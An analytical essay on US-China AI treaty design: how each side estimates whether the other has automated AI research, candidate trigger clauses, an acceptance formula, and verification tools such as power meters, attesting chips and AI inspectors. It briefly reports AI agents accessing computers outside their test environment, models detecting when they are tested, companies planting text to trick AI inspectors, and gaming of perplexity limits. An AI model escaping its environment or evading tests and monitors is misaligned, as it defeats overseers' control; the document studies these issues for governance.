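Once Beijing allows for the overlap between disclosures and executives' statements, its 78% estimate is no longer high enough to justify suspending its obligations. After Washington loses access to Chinese models, its 27% estimate could still justify a diplomatic inquiry.

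The last row of the table is no longer purely hypothetical. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers what Washington might do if China were about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It recommends running an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages in which the report discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) reports that Stokes also wants Washington to consider whether strikes on Chinese data centers would be feasible, including before China reaches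 AGI.

At an event in September, Stokes called for planning rather than an attack, saying that the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

In the worked example, a government needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 400 to get from 20% to 99%. Beijing's evidence, which is much stronger than Washington's, comes to 24. A stolen memo with a ratio of 20 would take Beijing past 99%. But if the rival might have planted the memo, its ratio could fall to about 3, as in the earlier example, and Beijing would reach only 95%. That would leave a one-in-twenty chance of bombing a nuclear power over a mistake, which is very high. Even if a government were certain of the crossing, a strike might not work, since the rival could keep copies of its models elsewhere and its researchers would still know how to build them.

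### Objections to acting on such estimates

The most obvious objection is that the numbers are invented. An analyst who wants to reach 80% can choose ratios that produce it, and "78%" looks more scientific than "probably". Writing the ratios down at least lets colleagues challenge them one at a time. Reporting a range also helps. If the ratio for Chinese models could be from 2 to 5, Washington's estimate runs from 43% to 65%, and a minister should see both figures.

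Governments can also check some ratios against data from their own companies. Washington could ask Anthropic or OpenAI, in confidence, how much of their research AI was leading at various dates, then compare the answers with what an outsider could have seen at the time. The results might not transfer well to Chinese companies, which have fewer chips and publish different things, but they would be better than guesses.

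CNAS raises the possibility that the arrival of AGI might be neither a distinct event nor observable. The same could be true of research automation. If AI takes over a little more of the work each month, an estimate of whether the rival has automated AI research depends heavily on where the analyst sets the threshold.

Other objections concern the use of force. William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, told the newspaper that striking data centers because of how China might later use them would be "the height of recklessness". SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* reports that Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state-run Global Times, threatened that China would answer such a strike with missiles against the American mainland. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but the harm of a false alarm does depend partly on how the other side responds.

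Some strategists expect governments to use force anyway. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast that great powers will attack a rival's data centers, with cyberattacks or even weapons, to stop it from building superintelligence first. If that forecast is right, leaders may act with much less than 99% confidence, because they will see a miss as a threat to their country's survival. If the formula counts a miss as equally harmful as a mistaken strike, the threshold falls from 99% to 50%, and Washington's estimate of 50% would meet it.

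Time pressure could have a similar effect. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of crisis exercises about the arrival of AGI. Participants' recommendations depended on how long they thought the government had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those procedures include the reviews in which someone might notice that two reports came from the same engineer.

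*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views about where the main danger lies. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which neither country knows how far the other has got, and argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. In the worked example, Beijing is 86% sure that an American company has crossed the milestone, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that none has. If none has, Washington would face a rival preparing for something that hadn't happened, and would have good reason to want Beijing's estimate to be more accurate.

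## Testing trigger definitions against what each side can see

Before two governments can agree to act once AI has automated AI research, they need to define when that has happened. Negotiators could base this trigger on computing power, test scores, AI's share of the research work, the speed of improvement or accidents. Each requires different evidence, and the United States and China don't have equal access to it.

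A government has two main reasons to object to a trigger definition. It may be unable to tell whether its rival has crossed the threshold, or it may have to reveal too much about its own companies. The sample clauses below are illustrations, not proposals from either government.

### Computing power used

> Each party notifies the other before a company in its territory starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations.

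Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) analyses a US-Chinese agreement much like this one. The agreement would give both countries warning while leaving them free to keep developing AI. Daley thinks it could appeal to both if neither expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A leading country that expected to stay ahead permanently would lose by giving warning.

Both governments already know the threshold of 10^26 operations, which appears in the FRONTIER Act and, according to the account linked to CCTV, in China's draft export rules. It is a poor guide to research automation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below it, so a company could automate most of its research without having to notify anyone. Daley adds that a developer could split one run across several firms or countries, and that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer on each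 answer, without a new training run. The threshold could also cause a false alarm, since a company can do a very large run in which people make every decision.

Neither government can see the other country's training runs from outside. Each can only judge whether its rival has enough chips and power for one, and Beijing can do this more accurately. But Beijing may not like a clause requiring notice of large runs, because a notice would show how many advanced chips a Chinese company has, including any smuggled ones.

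Negotiators could instead limit how companies divide their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose this division, have an independent auditor check it, and use no more than 15% of their computing power to make models more capable. In their example disclosure, that work takes 64% and serving customers takes 19%. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year.

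Capping the percentage of computing power that companies can use for AI research would target research automation more directly, because it limits the experiments themselves. But neither government can see from abroad how companies divide their computing power, so both would depend on the auditor. A percentage cap would also leave the American advantage in place. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American computing power at nine times China's. If American companies had 900 units and Chinese companies 100, a 15% cap would leave them with 135 and 15 units for this research. Beijing would probably object to that, and Washington would object to a cap that gave both countries the same number of units.

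### Scores of released models

> Obligations begin when a model that a company has released scores 155 or more on an agreed index.

Both governments can check whether this clause has been met. Washington can download Chinese models, and Beijing can pay to use American ones, although their refusals may lower the score.

The score is imprecise enough that two governments could read the same result and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The best models gain 16.6 points a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The interval therefore covers about five months of progress, which is as long as many estimates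 of China's lag.

Companies can avoid triggering the clause by keeping their best models to themselves, or by weakening one skill before release, as Moonshot did with hacking. In either case, the rival would not see that the threshold had been crossed. A company that copied a stronger model could cause a false alarm, because its model's score would rise without any automated research.

Beijing has the better reason to object to the clause. Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can measure those models thoroughly, while an American company could use a much stronger model internally for months without crossing the threshold. Washington should worry too, because Chinese companies could escape their obligations by ending open releases, and American analysts would then lose their best evidence.

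### Scores of internal models

> Each party reports within 14 days when any model inside a company scores 155 or more, whether or not the company plans to release it.

This wording closes the loophole for unreleased models. It would also cover pure research models, such as the one behind most of the agents in OpenAI's July incident.

Beijing already gets some of these scores without a treaty. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan published a chart of Anthropic's internal scores. The next morning, Beijing time, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported in Chinese that the chart included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Washington seems to have nothing comparable from a Chinese company.

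Washington would object that it couldn't check China's reports. A company could leave its strongest model untested, or test a weakened copy, and the rival wouldn't learn that the model had crossed the trigger threshold. Generous test conditions, such as letting a model try each problem a hundred times, could cause a false alarm. Beijing might also object, because its companies would have to reveal models they now keep secret.

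A trigger could start a mandatory waiting period. Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Analysts in Beijing can read that promise but can't see whether Anthropic's researchers keep it. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that even a rule like this needs audited figures on computing power, since a company could otherwise break it on chips that nobody monitors.

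### The share of research done by AI

> Obligations begin when AI systems choose and run more than half of a company's experiments, measured by the computing power the experiments use.

This clause comes closest to what both governments want to know. Measuring by computing power prevents thousands of trivial experiments from triggering it, but it can also miss a company where AI chooses nearly all the experiments. For example, if agents chose 900 small experiments that used 40% of a company's research compute, and people chose one enormous experiment that used the rest, the company would still be under the threshold.

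The result also depends on who counts as having chosen an experiment. If an agent designs a hundred experiments and a manager approves them all with one click, the company could list them as human decisions, and the rival would miss that the trigger had been crossed. If a person tells an agent to try every setting of a training program, the company might count hundreds of routine runs as the agent's own choices and raise a false alarm.

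Beijing could check an American declaration against published figures, such as the 12% of research compute that Anthropic's AI-driven research used in one week of July. Washington would have little more than MiniMax's claim about its researchers' workflow to check a Chinese declaration against, and would probably object to the clause for that reason.

The right threshold depends on how fast the share rises. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028. A trigger at 50% gives useful warning if the share takes years to rise from half to nearly all. If the rise takes only months, the two governments might still be arguing about the first quarterly figures when people stop choosing experiments altogether.

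### The speed of improvement

> Obligations begin when a company's best models improve, over six months, at more than twice their average rate in 2024 and 2025.

Analysts could calculate the speed of AI progress from test scores without knowing how a company works, but different tests give different speeds. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. A clause with a threshold of 50% would have taken effect under Epoch AI's index but not under METR's time horizons. It would also have been a false alarm, since reasoning models, rather than automated AI research, probably explain the increase.

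Access to a company's own data doesn't settle whether a trigger has been met either. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that progress had doubled in speed, but the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Depending on which figure is used, Anthropic could be over the sample clause's threshold or well under it.

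Anthropic had a similar problem with its own thresholds. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded two overall, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed its early warning threshold. Two rival governments are unlikely to agree from abroad on whether a threshold has been crossed if the company and an evaluator with extensive access can't be sure.

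Either government could miss a company crossing the threshold if that company releases its models slowly. Beijing would also object, because a country that is catching up can improve faster than the leader just by copying methods or buying more chips.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually appeared, then for a passage of n tokens:

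log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. A log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning. They also call it pretraining loss.

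OpenAI published the figure for 13 models, tested on text from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admitted it had only a small amount of test text.

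Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. At the recent rate, models would pass through that range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the earlier rate. If two governments exchanged figures every quarter, models could pass through the whole range between exchanges.

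Pachocki was addressing companies, but negotiators could write the same limit into a treaty. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity to computing power because perplexity falls when a company finds better training methods, even if it uses no more chips. But perplexity measures the result of research, not whether people or AI did it, so it is a doubtful trigger for automation in particular. Pachocki considers it useful "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

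Comparing log-perplexity between companies also requires accounting for how their models divide text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −1,000 for both. If one model divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.8. If the other divides it into 1,600, its log-perplexity is 0.625, which is below a limit of 0.7 even though it predicts no better. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard.

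Kaplan raised more serious problems in his reply on December 4. He welcomed the idea but argued that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he compared OpenAI's own models using Anthropic's scores for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

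Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change the training in ways that worsen the loss without really weakening the model. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity, because it gives a probability of zero to something that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice environments contributed to some recent incidents.

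Ivanov's measurements support the point about reinforcement learning. He compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. If closed models behave similarly, and Ivanov is not sure they do, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

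Ivanov could measure perplexity from outside the companies because they had released their base models, the versions that exist before reinforcement learning. He used text written after the models' training data ended, and found that code and ordinary web pages gave similar results. He had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine, but a government institute could use a bigger one. Washington could therefore measure Chinese models for as long as companies release the base versions.

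Beijing can't measure Claude or GPT the same way. Customers get the finished model and usually see few or none of its probabilities. OpenAI's test text is private, so nobody outside the company can repeat its measurement. Beijing now knows more American figures than before, but it would probably still object to a perplexity clause because it would have to trust the published curves. Washington would have the same difficulty with any base model that a Chinese company did not release.

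Kaplan suggested also tracking how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these measures would describe a company's progress much better than perplexity does, but a foreign government couldn't check any of them for unreleased models.

### Reported incidents

> Each party reports within 72 hours if AI agents at a company gain access, without permission, to computers outside their test environment.

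IFP notes that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have reported incidents similar to OpenAI's in July, though less complex. An analyst in Beijing can read about all of them. Some incidents also become known without the company's help, because the agents break into someone else's computers and the victim notices. If the victim is in another country, that country's government may hear of it early. When an escape stays inside one company's network, there is no outside victim to notice it.

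Incidents show how well a company controls its agents, not how much of the research the agents do. A careful company could automate nearly all of its research without an accident, and the rival would not notice that it had crossed the threshold. A badly configured test could cause a false alarm at a company where people still do most of the research. The clause would also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since those that monitor their agents closely will find more to report.

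Washington would probably object, because American companies face reporters, state laws and outside investigators, while a Chinese company could more easily keep an accident quiet. The clause would be more acceptable if it required only a phone call between the two governments, because a false alarm would then do little harm.

### A simple acceptance test

A government deciding whether to sign can weigh the benefit of a clause against what could go wrong. It should accept if:

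B > m × Cm + f × Cf + D

B is the benefit if the clause works. Cm is the loss if the rival crosses the threshold and the government fails to notice, and m is the chance of that happening over the life of the agreement. Cf is the loss from a false alarm, and f is the chance of one. D is the loss from what the government must reveal about its own companies.

Suppose a miss does 20 units of harm to either government, a false alarm does 5, and disclosure does 1, and the chance of a false alarm is 10%. The numbers here and in the table are illustrative and are based on the assumption that Beijing sees more of American research than Washington sees of China's.

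| Clause | Government | Benefit | Chance of a miss | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Cost of disclosure | Total cost | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research share | Washington | 10 | 0.6 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 13.5 | No |
| Research share | Beijing | 10 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Computing power | Washington | 8 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Computing power | Beijing | 8 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |

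The research-share clause would be more valuable if it worked, because it tracks automation more closely than the compute clause does. But both governments have to sign, and Washington would sign it only if it could get its chance of a miss below 42.5%. Both would sign the compute clause, although it is the poorer measure.

Washington accepts the compute clause by a margin of only half a point. It would refuse if its chance of a miss rose from 30% to 33%, or if officials concluded from Anthropic's disclosure about small training runs that the clause was worth 7 rather than 8.

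Suppose Washington has the better view, perhaps because American intelligence has got into Chinese companies' networks while American companies have stopped publishing. If the two governments swap their chances of a miss, Washington accepts the research-share clause at a loss of 5.5 and Beijing rejects it at 13.5. Both still accept the compute clause. On these numbers, the research-share clause fails because of the size of the visibility gap, so negotiators don't need to know which side sees more to choose between the clauses.

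Real governments would argue about every number. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both figures reflected how much uncertainty each government was politically willing to accept, and neither came from seismologists. The treaty the two governments signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to detect.

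American opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on the geology and on how much else the cheat had to hide. Opponents could assume everything would go right for the cheat and conclude that nobody could verify a ban. An opponent of an AI agreement could do the same with hidden data centers or mislabelled experiments, and raise m until the clause failed.

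The cost of disclosure is just as hard to settle. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to check compliance can also reveal the other side's weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Records of experiments are more like fermenters, because a list showing who chose each experiment would also show what the company is working on. If that raised Beijing's cost of disclosure from 1 to 5, its total for the research-share clause would be 9.5, and Beijing would only just accept the clause.

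More detailed records would lower m, a government's chance of missing a crossing, but they would raise D because its own companies would have to hand over equally detailed records.

### Would an agreement bind only the more visible country?

An American senator might object that the research-share clause would bind the United States in practice and China only on paper. The argument has four premises:

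1. Beijing can see more of American research automation than Washington can see of China's.
2. A government keeps its promises when its rival can see whether it does.
3. A government breaks its promises when its rival can't see.
4. The United States would slow down while China didn't, and would end up worse off than with no agreement.

Whether Beijing can see more than Washington depends on the clause. American companies publish more about how they work, but Chinese companies release more of their models, so a Chinese official could reasonably make the senator's argument about a clause on released models. Espionage could change which side sees more.

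Visibility alone doesn't force a government to comply. Washington could dispute Beijing's reading of the evidence, just as people can dispute whether Anthropic has doubled its speed, or it could withdraw from the agreement. The senator has a stronger argument, which is that if Congress wrote the obligation into law, American companies would probably comply even if Beijing could see nothing, because they would face courts, shareholders and whistleblowers.

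The longer China hides a crossing, the more likely Washington is to discover it. If Washington had a 20% chance of discovering it in each half-year, it would have a 59% chance within two years. This helps less when AI is improving quickly. Daley warns that monitors who detect a forbidden run only after the company has trained and copied the model provide information, but too late for it to serve as a warning.

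Beijing may also want to comply for its own reasons. State-funded researchers in Shanghai already test models for uncontrolled AI research, which suggests that some people in China worry about losing control of it. No one knows whether the leadership worries enough to hold back when it could cheat without getting caught. As Daley notes, verification can't create a shared interest in restraint.

The claim that the United States would end up worse off is the easiest to challenge. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That works only if American research slows down. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, objects that a limit on trained models would let companies keep collecting better methods, which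 China could then steal. The paper's argument is therefore stronger for a cap on research compute than for a limit on perplexity. It also assumes that Chinese companies still depend on American work, and they would depend on it less if they had secretly automated their own research.

Another reply from Parrack is that the main American advantage over China is computing power, not a few months' lead in research. As AI takes over more of the research, extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so a country with nine times the computing power could slow down for a while without losing its lead. Parrack acknowledges that this could fail, for example if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls broke down. The ratio is also uncertain, since estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 14%.

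The senator should also compare the agreement with having no agreement, in which case a Chinese company could automate its research in secret just as easily. Under the agreement, the United States would lose the progress its own companies gave up, and they might have to give it up sooner than Chinese companies if they crossed the trigger first. That loss would be close to nothing if crossing the trigger only required Washington to notify Beijing, but large if it required American companies to stop.

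## Narrowing the visibility gap by agreement

In the worked example, Washington rejected the research-share clause because it had a 60% chance of missing a Chinese crossing. The two governments could lower that chance by agreeing to show each other more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that a country's declarations are true and checking that it isn't hiding anything else. The seven tools below are ordered roughly from least to most intrusive. They mainly help check declarations, because finding hidden sites still depends largely on intelligence work and on tracking chips.

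### Shared definitions and declarations

A declaration is a state's formal statement to the other party about its own activities. Two declarations are comparable only if both governments mean the same thing by their terms, and Chinese and American experts have some practice at this. Since October 2019, a Tsinghua University security centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI, which produced three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

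The hardest word to define in the research-share clause is "choose". The governments could agree, for instance, that an AI system chose an experiment unless a person proposed it or substantially changed its design. An experiment that a manager only approved with one click would then still count as the AI system's choice.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that at least five employees from different divisions sign a company's statements. American law already makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher considers signed statements easy to introduce but ineffective against a highly competent cheat. The statements would still help Washington, because a whistleblower or a leaked document can later contradict a precise false figure. Beijing would gain less, since American companies already publish similar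 figures.

The governments may soon have a way to exchange such statements. After the September summit, the White House said the two countries had agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

### Joint tests of models

Each government could also let the other test its companies' unreleased models. Scher and Thiergart see three difficulties: confirming that the tested model is the one the company uses, protecting both sides' secrets, and designing tests that measure the right thing. A trusted execution environment could help with the first two. It is a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and prevents either from seeing the other's data. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions to be available soon but doubted that existing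 chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

China would probably gain more from joint tests, because it can't download the strongest American models even after their release. The United States would get its first direct look at what Chinese companies hold back. But Scher warns that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a score can justify further investigation but isn't conclusive.

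### Meters in data centers

Chips draw electricity in different patterns when training a model than when running a finished one, so software can often identify which they are doing from meter readings. IFP notes that inspectors could use such meters without any sensitive information leaving the building.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software learned the pattern of current during permitted work, which here meant answering queries and sitting idle, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It needed no examples of forbidden training. It detected all 188 periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

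The test covered a single chip and a model less than a ten-thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If every chip in a 50,000-chip data center produced false alarms at the same rate as the test chip, inspectors would get about 5,700 an hour, so they would have to combine readings from many chips before acting. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss hidden training, so inspectors would need to supervise the recording.

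A meter is well suited to checking a cap on training or a promise that certain chips only serve customers. It is much less useful for checking the research-share clause, because it could not easily distinguish a research agent from a customer's chatbot. Washington would gain more from meters than Beijing would, since some American companies already publish how they divide their computing power.

### Chips that report what they run

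A chip could hold a secret digital key and use it to sign a statement identifying the code it was running. Inspectors could check the signature without seeing the company's data. Nvidia's chips already have a limited version of this, called Confidential Computing.

Baker and colleagues think built-in reporting could eventually give inspectors the clearest view, but both governments would have to trust the chips' makers, including Nvidia for Beijing and Huawei for Washington. A state that extracted the key from a chip could forge its reports. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which a separate secure processor monitors the chip from inside a tamper-proof case. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, IFP still considered none of these technologies mature.

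A simpler check would reveal only a chip's rough location. Trusted servers in known places would send the chip a message and time its reply. Signals travel through fibre-optic cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive, and suggests that governments could use export enforcement to establish that such tools work before relying on them in a treaty. Washington would benefit most, because the method could reveal when a licensed chip had moved. However, anyone holding chips already smuggled into China could stop them from replying.

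### Re-running a sample of the work

IFP suggests that companies record the code, data and result of every computing job, and that inspectors rerun a random sample of jobs to see whether they get the same results. If 1% of the records were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one false record 95% of the time.

The company must not be able to rewrite its records once it knows which ones the inspectors want. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable into or out of the building. The device would compute a digital fingerprint of everything that passed, and data altered afterward would no longer match its fingerprint.

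The re-running needs a data center that both countries trust not to leak their secrets. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to achieve. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful that the two sides could build and verify one within a few years.

Re-running an experiment could confirm that an AI agent had produced a particular design and how much computing power the experiment used, but not whether the manager who approved the design had read it. Both governments would gain from re-runs, but Washington would gain more because it has less evidence to check Chinese declarations against than Beijing has for American ones.

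### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under rules that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. For the research-share clause, inspectors might pick twenty experiments from a company's list. The company would show who had proposed each one and what people had changed, but redact the method and the results. Inspectors could also interview the staff involved. Washington would gain the most, because it would see records that no Chinese company publishes.

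Governments could start physical inspections now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as "currently deployable", although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The United States has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, scored 31 arms control agreements on features that include how much access inspectors get, whether they are independent, and whether visits are automatic, all of which Washington and Beijing would have to settle.

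Arms inspectors have sometimes checked compliance while seeing very little of the weapons. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from a closed canister. AI research has no comparable physical signature for inspectors to measure.

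Inspectors also need to know where to look. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3 could each have been developed with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever done so.

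### AI inspectors that report only a verdict

An AI inspector could read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, answer one agreed question and then wipe its memory. Washington might learn only that AI systems had chosen less than half of the company's experiments. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a design for monitoring chatbots in which both parties sign a plan and an open-source model carries it out inside a trusted execution environment. Neither party can add a question without the other's signature. But a company might plant text that tricks the inspector, and IFP expects a constant contest between such tricks and defences against them.

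*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no method can carry out every check that depends on an outside source, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test, while guaranteeing that the checker learns only the verdict. For example, a buyer who wants a laboratory to test a secret drug molecule has to send the molecule to the laboratory. This limit disappears if the outside source signs its answers digitally. The drug's owner can then have the test done and prove to the buyer that the molecule passed, without revealing what it is.

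Under the research-share clause, a joint panel of experts might have to rule on whether a person's edits to an experiment were substantial. If the panel signed its rulings, a company could use them to prove that the share was less than half without showing Washington the experiments. The panel would still see the experiments, so both governments would have to trust its members.

The last column of the table assumes that Beijing starts with the better view of how the rival's companies work.

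| Tool | Readiness | What it could confirm | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and declarations | Ready now | What a government will formally state | Washington |
| Joint tests | Partly ready | The skill of unreleased models | Beijing |
| Meters | Early trials | Whether chips train models or run them | Washington |
| Chips that report | Basic features exist, not secure against states | Which code a chip runs, or where the chip is | Both, but Washington for location |
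| Re-running a sample | Needs a trusted data center | Whether records match the real work | Washington, slightly |
| Managed access | Ready now | Who proposed a sample of experiments | Washington |
| AI inspectors | Early research | Who proposed all the recorded experiments | Washington |

Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, according to some optimistic counts that IFP cites. Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. An agreement that took effect before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, would therefore have to rely mostly on declarations, interviews and visits.

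### How proof can expose secrets

The main obstacle, which Coe and Vaynman identified, is that the access needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses. They think the problem is worst when a state can't monitor its rival on its own and must enter places where permitted and forbidden work happen together. An AI laboratory is such a place, since the same researchers may design some experiments themselves and let AI agents choose others on the same day.

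Vaynman and Volpe explain that a technology is harder to inspect when its forbidden version is difficult to tell apart from permitted ones and when it is deeply mixed into civilian industry. Both are true of biotechnology, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley, who describes their work, adds that ordinary political disputes, including those over commercial secrets and export controls, also contributed to the failure of talks to create one.

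In his view, AI data centers fall between missile silos and fermenters. They are large and need a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector who checks how busy the chips are could also learn how quickly a country can gather computing power in a crisis.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington demanded seven. The number mattered because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Each visit would have offered reassurance and a chance to spy. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

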